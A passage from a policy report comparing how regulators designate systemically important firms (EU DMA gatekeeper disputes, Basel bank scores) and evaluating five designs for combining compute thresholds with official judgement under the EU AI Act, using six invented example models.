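Competitors can also dispute an exception. The Norwegian browser maker Opera sued to make the Commission designate Edge, and lost on 2 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). The ruling came two and a half years after the decision it upheld. *EU court ruling preserves status quo*, a statement by the Browser Choice Alliance, which campaigns for Edge's designation, emphasises that Edge had met all the relevant thresholds.

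### ByteDance's challenge

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, agreed that it met the numerical thresholds but argued that they were misleading. It asked the General Court for a fast procedure and lost the case on 17 July 2024, eight months after bringing it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Digital Markets Act* (2024), gives the General Court's answers to ByteDance's three main arguments.

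ByteDance pointed out that its high market value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was low. The court replied that this value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed that ByteDance had money to spend and could earn more from those users.

The company also argued that TikTok did not lock users in, because many of them were also active on other networks. The court gave more weight to how fast TikTok had grown and how much time users, especially young people, spent on it. At a later hearing, ByteDance's lawyer said that 70 to 80 percent of users also use several other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission answered that some groups might still depend on TikTok.

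Finally, ByteDance argued that it was a challenger and that Meta and Google had successfully attacked its position with similar services. The court found that TikTok had kept growing despite these rivals and had reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. It also found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but none of them changed the result.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. In October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises that court, recommended dismissing the parts of the appeal he had been asked to consider (analysed in Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). Biondi thinks a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong. It must do more than raise doubts, but it need not come close to certainty. If its arguments meet this standard, the Commission must open a market investigation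 before it can reject them.

Biondi would also require a company to submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. Schrepel criticizes this and contrasts the DMA with ordinary competition law, in which the authority bears the burden of proof and companies can present new evidence in court. The difference seems intentional, since EU legislators wanted a faster procedure than competition law offers, but it gives a company only one good opportunity to correct a mistaken presumption.

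The opinion matters to AI providers because the AI Act reuses much of the DMA's wording on rebuttal, including "sufficiently substantiated arguments". A court could still read the AI Act more generously, because an AI provider may have to argue about a model it hasn't trained yet, whereas a platform has years of figures when it notifies.

ByteDance and the Commission also disagreed about what a threshold is for. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance told the judges that a law meant for established giants was catching fast-growing challengers. The Commission replied that fast growth was the reason to act, since regulators should step in before a platform becomes untouchable. Mora reports in *TikTok Attempted to Circumvent the DMA by Claiming It Was Illegal* that Apple and Meta have also disputed gatekeeper designations. The Court of Justice has still not ruled on TikTok, more than three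 years after its designation.

### Designation below the DMA's thresholds

Cloud providers are the clearest example of companies that the DMA's numerical thresholds missed. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure have about 28 and 21 percent of the world market, according to Kirkwood, and thousands of organisations depend on them. But they sell mainly through contracts with companies, which makes their individual users difficult to count, and neither met the thresholds. The law listed cloud computing as a regulated service from the start, but its user threshold suits social networks much better.

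The Commission opened qualitative investigations into AWS and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025 and aimed to finish within twelve months, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. It sent both companies preliminary findings on 25 June 2026 and designated them as gatekeepers on 8 December, almost 13 months after the investigations opened, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to leave, and that large investments in AI services increase customers' dependence.

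The Commission decided an earlier qualitative case faster, designating Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, in April 2024 after about eight months. Officials had less to find out because Apple was already a gatekeeper for its very similar phone system and the number of iPadOS users was close to the threshold.

The wait before an investigation can delay compliance more than the investigation itself. AWS and Azure were already the leading cloud providers when the Commission made its first designations in September 2023, but it didn't begin investigating them until more than two years later. They will not have to comply until June 2027.

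### The Basel score for global banks

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the major economies, identifies global systemically important banks by combining many numbers into one score for each bank. These are banks whose failure could spread across borders, and they must hold extra capital. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes the list every November.

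The method has five categories: size, connections with other financial companies, substitutability (how hard it would be to replace the bank's services), complexity and cross-border business. Thirteen indicators, such as payments processed, feed into them. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks. They express this share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, and combine the indicators into a score for each category. The final score is the average of the five categories:

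score = (A + B + min(C, 500) + D + E)/5,

where C is substitutability and counts for no more than 500 points. An EU regulation that applies the method, available from Eurlexa (2016), sets the cut-off at 130 points. Banks above it go into "buckets" 100 points wide, starting with 130 to 229, and a higher bucket requires more capital.

Suppose a bank scores 200 for size, 150 for connections, 800 for substitutability, and 100 each for complexity and cross-border business. Without the limit, it would score 1,350/5 = 270 points and belong in the second bucket. With the limit, its substitutability score counts as only 500, so it scores 1,050/5 = 210 and belongs in the first. The Basel Committee added the limit to correct the formula after finding in 2013 that substitutability had more effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments or the safekeeping of assets.

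A bank's score is relative because each indicator is a share of a total. If every bank doubles in size, no score changes. The scores of all the banks in the sample total at most 10,000 points, so no more than 76 banks can reach 130. A fixed threshold for a bank's assets, or for a model's training compute, does not cap the number of banks or models that supervisors must handle.

Supervisors can also override the score, but they have to defend the decision to other supervisors. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a bank may be in a higher or lower bucket than its score indicates. The Basel Committee (2014) allows this only in exceptional cases, which it and the Financial Stability Board both examine. Under the EU regulation, national authorities calculate the scores by 1 September and must explain in writing by 1 November if they have added a bank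 or moved one to a higher bucket (Eurlexa).

The list of global systemically important banks is very stable. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the list of 25 November 2026 has the same 29 banks as the year before. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one.

Banks seem to respond to the formula more by arranging their accounts than by challenging it in court. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures for most indicators, because some banks appeared to shrink their business shortly before the reporting date. This is better evidence of companies adjusting to a threshold than anything yet available for AI.

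A bank can also be dangerous without being on the list. SVB, for example, was far too small to qualify. And correctly identifying a systemically important company doesn't guarantee that its duties are strong enough. Credit Suisse was on the list and held the extra capital, but in the month SVB failed, it came so close to collapse that the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over.

### Speed, disputes and missed companies

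| Procedure | Time to decide | Disputes | Who it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank bank threshold | Automatic for a bank; eight years before Congress changed the number | Mainly lobbying over the number | SVB, after Congress raised the threshold |
| Council's judgement | About 17 months for MetLife | One of three insurers sued, and won | Hard to establish |
| DMA thresholds | 45 working days after notification | ByteDance, Apple and Meta disputed designations | AWS and Azure |
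| DMA market investigation | About five months for iMessage, eight for iPadOS and 13 for cloud services | Opera sued over Edge and lost | Companies the Commission does not investigate |
| Basel score | Once a year | Mainly over the formula | SVB, because of its size |

The numerical procedures decided individual cases much faster than the investigations did, but they did not produce fewer disputes overall, because companies then argued about the number, the formula or the exceptions. The cases are too few and too different to show that judgement itself made the investigations slower. The Council was examining a complicated insurance group under a new law, and the Commission was applying the DMA to cloud services for the first time.

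### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators of banks and platforms have years of reliable data. Auditors check a bank's accounts, and the DMA looks at user numbers over three financial years. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so a rule that required three years of use would never cover most models. Even the yearly Basel cycle would be slow for AI. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) notes that the November 2025 list of systemically important banks used data from the end of 2024, and the resulting capital requirements apply from January 2027. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year, and at that rate the largest training run would become 25 times as large in those two years.

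The difference also affects how long a threshold stays suitable. Congress took eight years to raise the threshold for banks fivefold, while the largest AI training runs grow by that factor in about a year.

The older laws also designate companies or services, which usually last much longer than a model. TikTok is still recognisably the service that the Commission designated in 2023, so the outcome of its appeal still matters, whereas an AI model would probably be obsolete before its appeal was decided. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*). That status belongs to the service, so it doesn't lapse when OpenAI replaces the model behind it.

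The quantitative criteria used in banking and digital markets track potential harm much more directly than training compute does for AI models. A bank's assets give a rough idea of how much money is at stake if it fails, and a platform's user count is part of what makes it a gateway. Officials assessing a bank can also study many earlier bank failures, but there is no comparable record of disasters caused by AI models.

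A bank supervisor who overlooks a company can usually designate it the next year and make it raise more capital, but an AI authority that overlooks a dangerous model can't fix the mistake by designating it later if the developer has already published the model's parameters.

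## Ways to combine a number with judgement in one procedure

A law can use a number to select models and officials' judgement to correct the selection. The errors that remain depend on which step comes first and on who has to prove what. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 resemble one of five designs or combine parts of several.

### Six models and five designs

This section uses six invented models to compare the designs. One has been on sale since 2024, and the other five are due for release in April 2027. Before those five, the largest training run used 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

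| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Abilities | Expected users in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 3 × 10^27 | Best general scores, very good at cyberattacks | 50 million |
| Older | 4 × 10^25 | Far behind the leaders, no serious dangerous ability | 300,000 |
| Distilled | 6 × 10^24 | A few months behind the leaders, very good at cyberattacks, parameters to be published | 2 million |
| Biology | 2 × 10^23 | Designs only proteins, could seriously help a skilled attacker | 3,000 |
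| Popular | 3 × 10^24 | Mediocre at everything, no serious dangerous ability | 40 million |
| Weather | 3 × 10^26 | Forecasts only the weather, very accurately | 500 |

Legislators who want to cover every model that could help cause a catastrophe would cover the frontier, distilled and biology models and leave out the other three. Those who also worry about reach would add the popular model. The example ignores the EU's condition that a model must be general-purpose, which would probably exclude the biology and weather models.

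Three of the designs use the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so differences between their results come from the procedure and not the number.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides, and on what evidence | When | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low filter, then tests | More than 10^24 FLOP | The authority, from capability tests | Before release | The authority must show that the model reaches a published cut-off |
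| Presumption with rapid rebuttal | More than 10^25 FLOP | The authority, from the provider's test results | Within 30 days of a request | The provider must show that its model is well behind the leaders and has no listed dangerous ability |
| Compute or capability | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a test result above a published cut-off | Nobody for compute, the authority for capability | Before training for compute, after a test for capability | The authority, for capability only |
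| Moving threshold | More than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far | Nobody for single models; the authority publishes a new number every three months | Before training | None beyond the compute figure |
| General rule with reserve power | More than 10^25 FLOP, or an individual designation | Nobody for compute; the authority for designation, from tests, user numbers and incidents | Before training for compute, usually after release for designation | The authority, for designation only |

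### A low filter followed by tests

In this design, compute determines only which models the authority tests. Pistillo and colleagues consider compute thresholds and capability tests complementary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also advises against using compute alone, partly because the amount needed varies enormously between kinds of model.

A filter of 10^24 FLOP selects every model in the example except the biology model. The authority classifies the frontier and distilled models as posing systemic risk and clears the other three. It decides before release, so it can still require safeguards before the distilled model's developer publishes the parameters.

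A low filter creates a lot of work. By the end of 2023, the database that Kumar and Manning used contained four models above 10^25 FLOP and 19 above 10^24. Suppose the lower filter brings in 160 new models in 2027, four times their median forecast for 10^25. If thoroughly evaluating each model takes four people three months, evaluating them all would take 160 person-years. According to Stan, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. If a quick screening takes one person two weeks, the authority could screen all 160 models in about seven person-years. Thoroughly evaluating the 25 most worrying ones would bring the total to about 32 person-years. The design therefore works only if the quick screening rarely misses a dangerous model.

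A model can also pass because nobody tested for the danger it poses. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute as the main trigger because, they argue, tests for dangerous capabilities don't address unknown ways in which a model might fail.

A separate filter of 10^23 FLOP for biological models would cover the biology model. Pistillo and colleagues see three problems with such filters. Officials may find it hard to verify how much of the training data was biological, legislators have to decide how much biological data is enough for the filter to apply, and the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall so low that a threshold becomes impractical. They also suggest that openly published models may warrant a lower threshold for some duties.

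### A presumption with rapid rebuttal

A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP takes on the duties but can ask for an exemption. In the example, the frontier model's provider has no grounds for one, while the providers of the older and weather models submit their test results and receive exemptions. The other three models never enter the procedure. Exemptions can only remove models from the regulated class, so this design misses the distilled and biology models even if officials handle every request well.

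Brundage and colleagues describe a similar idea for audits, in which regulators with technical knowledge could grant exemptions quickly. A decision within 30 days is realistic only if the question is narrow. Officials can compare benchmark scores in a few days, but they would need much longer to judge whether a capable model poses a systemic risk.

The greatest practical danger is that officials will receive more cases than they can decide promptly. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but only about 15 new models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. Suppose, then, that the providers of 60 models ask for an exemption as soon as the procedure opens. If each case takes two people three weeks, ten officials can decide about 75 cases a year. They would decide only five of the 60 cases within 30 days and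 would need more than nine months to decide them all.

Legislators therefore have to specify what happens when the authority misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as an exemption, dozens of models leave the regulated class without anyone examining them, and providers gain by applying all at once. If the duties continue until the authority decides, the procedure is no longer rapid. As a compromise, the law could suspend paperwork duties after 30 days but keep the duties to secure the model and report incidents.

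The authority could also reduce the number of requests. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models, which would give their providers less reason to contest designation. It would also help to exempt groups of models, such as all those that an accredited tester has placed at least two years behind the leading models and that have passed a short set of danger tests.

### Compute or capability

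A model can qualify for regulation through either its compute or its test results. Brundage and colleagues suggest one threshold for general capability and others for particular fields of risk, any one of which would be enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed effects, such as companies building a model into hiring decisions, as promising but acknowledges practical difficulties.

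This design can cover both the distilled model and the biology model. It also covers the older and weather models permanently, because meeting the compute condition is enough even if a model's test score is low.

Every extra condition can add harmless models to the regulated class but can't remove any. Suppose the law includes four danger tests, each of which wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless models that fail at least one test is

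1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5 percent.

Several tests together would flag 37 of 200 harmless models, whereas a single test would flag ten. The authority could reduce these errors by repeating any test that a model fails.

The design's main weakness is that nobody has to test a model below the compute threshold. A developer that suspects its model is good at cyberattacks can avoid the duties by not testing it. Legislators could close this gap by requiring tests above 10^24 FLOP, but that would add the low filter and its workload to the design.

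### A threshold that follows the frontier

Kumar and Manning describe a threshold that a regulator could reset every three months. At the start of each period, the regulator looks up the largest model trained so far. If it used M FLOP, the threshold for the next three months is

T = M/10^d,

where d is the distance from the frontier in powers of ten. With d = 1 and M = 2 × 10^27, the threshold is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It covers the frontier and weather models, leaves out the older and popular ones, and misses the distilled and biology models.

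The number of models captured by such a threshold should stay fairly steady, which would help the authority plan its staffing. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2025 to 2028 are six to eight new models a year for d = 0.5, 14 to 16 for d = 1 and 20 to 24 for d = 1.5. However, their 90 percent interval for d = 1 in 2028 runs from seven to 35. When they applied their method to 2021, it gave a median of nine, but the true count was 19.

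The formula also produces some odd results. Suppose a company finishes a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP in February, which raises the threshold to 6 × 10^26 on 1 April. The law then covers a model of 4 × 10^26 FLOP that another developer finishes in March, but not an identical one finished in April. A company could therefore exempt its rivals' models from regulation by training a very large model, even if that model turned out to be disappointing. Developers can rely on one thing, which is that the threshold won't fall unless someone corrects an estimate, because it depends on the largest run to date.

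*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that would rise over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems. This makes sense if the newest models pose most of the danger. But if the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold passes 3 × 10^27 FLOP about 17 months after the frontier model's release. A developer could then train an equally dangerous model without having any duties.

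AI companies face a similar problem when they judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as the models already available. Each release may add little risk even as the total becomes large, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that this increase can go undetected if the baseline keeps shifting.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust a threshold in nearly the opposite way. They propose a global system for stopping training runs above a compute limit, and would use broad capability tests to keep that limit up to date. If a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models, an expert panel could adjust the limit. They would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

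The two approaches soon produce very different thresholds. Suppose both start at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. After two years, the threshold that follows the largest run is 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is 225 times the threshold that follows a fixed ability, which is about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the case for their formula depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

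A regulator could combine the approaches by capping the moving threshold at D, the lowest compute at which testers have found a specified dangerous ability:

T = min(M/10, D).

In the example, the distilled model would lower the cap to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the law would again cover the older model. If the biology model also counted, the cap would fall to 2 × 10^23 and the law would cover all six. The regulator would therefore need separate caps for different fields, or a way to exempt harmless models.

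### A general rule with a reserve power

Under this design, the frontier, older and weather models enter the regulated class because of their compute. The authority can add any of the other three by designation. This is the only one of the five designs that can cover the popular model in the example, because officials can consider its 40 million users.

Designation may come too late for the distilled model, because a developer that has already published the model's parameters can do little more than report incidents and warn users.

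Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy for ESM3, preferably together with clearer guidelines. They also suggest using other laws, for example by adding biological models to the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and need a licence for export. The list currently covers some biotechnology but no biological AI models. Export controls would not stop someone inside the EU from misusing a model, so they could only supplement the safety duties.

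The main weakness of a reserve power is that officials may never use it. The European Commission has had such a power since August 2025 but has not announced any designations. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the Commission's internal plan, reports that the Commission will prioritise a review of the compute threshold and set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria.

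Officials have reasons not to use the power to designate a model. Designating one takes staff time and may lead to a lawsuit, while not designating it usually has no visible consequences unless something goes wrong.

Legislators could require the authority to review the strongest models below the threshold every six months and publish its reasons for designating or not designating each one. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study which found that American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline. The study covered reviews of general rules, but deadlines would probably also make reviews of individual models more likely.

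### Results for the six models

In the table, "missed" means that a dangerous model escapes the duties.

| Model | Low filter, then tests | Presumption with rapid rebuttal | Compute or capability | Moving threshold | General rule with reserve power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Covered before release | Covered from training | Covered from training | Covered from training | Covered from training |
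| Older | Tested and cleared | Covered until its rebuttal succeeds | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Distilled | Covered before release | Missed | Covered once someone tests it | Missed | Missed until designation |
| Biology | Missed | Missed | Covered once someone tests it | Missed | Missed until designation |
| Popular | Tested and cleared | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if designated |
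| Weather | Tested and cleared | Covered until its rebuttal succeeds | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Remaining errors | One dangerous model missed | Two dangerous models missed | Two harmless models covered, and dangerous ones missed if nobody tests them | Two dangerous models missed, one harmless model covered | Two harmless models covered, and dangerous ones missed if officials don't act |

The low filter has the fewest errors here, and with a separate filter for biology it would have none. But the example assumes that the tests are accurate, which favours this design. If the quick screening failed to detect the distilled model's skill at cyberattacks, the low filter would miss two dangerous models, as many as the presumption does, and would cost much more to run.

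The errors also differ in seriousness. Covering the weather model wastes some of its developer's money, while missing the biology model could contribute to a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues point out that people differ in which error they would rather tolerate, so they may prefer different designs even if they agree on the facts.

### The chairs' recommendations for the EU

The EU already combines a rebuttable presumption with a reserve power. In July 2025, when the Commission published the final Code of Practice, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended changes to this arrangement. Their statement is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

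The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, based on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Kumar and Manning's forecast of about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest would fit this assumption if each provider released one to three of them a year. But the chairs warned that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and cited estimates of hundreds of models within a few years.

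They urged the Commission to use the tools it already has:

- update the threshold;
- set up a "rapid and reliable" way for providers to contest the presumption;
- explore thresholds based on factors other than compute, including capabilities;
- publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. More staff would shorten the queue of rebuttals, but raising the threshold would shorten it more. In the earlier example, ten of 36 officials needed more than nine months for 60 cases. With 100 staff and the same share working on rebuttals, those cases would take about three and a half months. If the Commission instead raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the forecast number of models above it at the end of 2026 would fall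 from 77 to 24. Perhaps nine providers would then have good grounds for a rebuttal, and the original ten officials could decide those cases in about six weeks.

Together, the recommendations also handle the six models well. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude the older model, and the weather model's provider could quickly obtain an exemption. Capability thresholds could cover the distilled and biology models if someone tested those models. The technical foresight unit proposed by the chairs would help with this. In their view, constant urgent deadlines left nobody at the AI Office with the job of following frontier developments and working out their consequences for its work.

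The enforcement priorities are the most doubtful of the four recommendations. They would spare the older model's provider some work without changing the law, but the Commission could revise them at any time, and a court would not have to follow them. They could also conflict with the capability thresholds. The biology model is far behind the frontier in general ability but may lead its own field, so the Commission would have to specify whether "frontier" refers to general ability or to ability in a particular field. If it refers only to general ability, the Commission could bring the biology model into the regulated class and then decline to enforce the duties that were the reason for including it.
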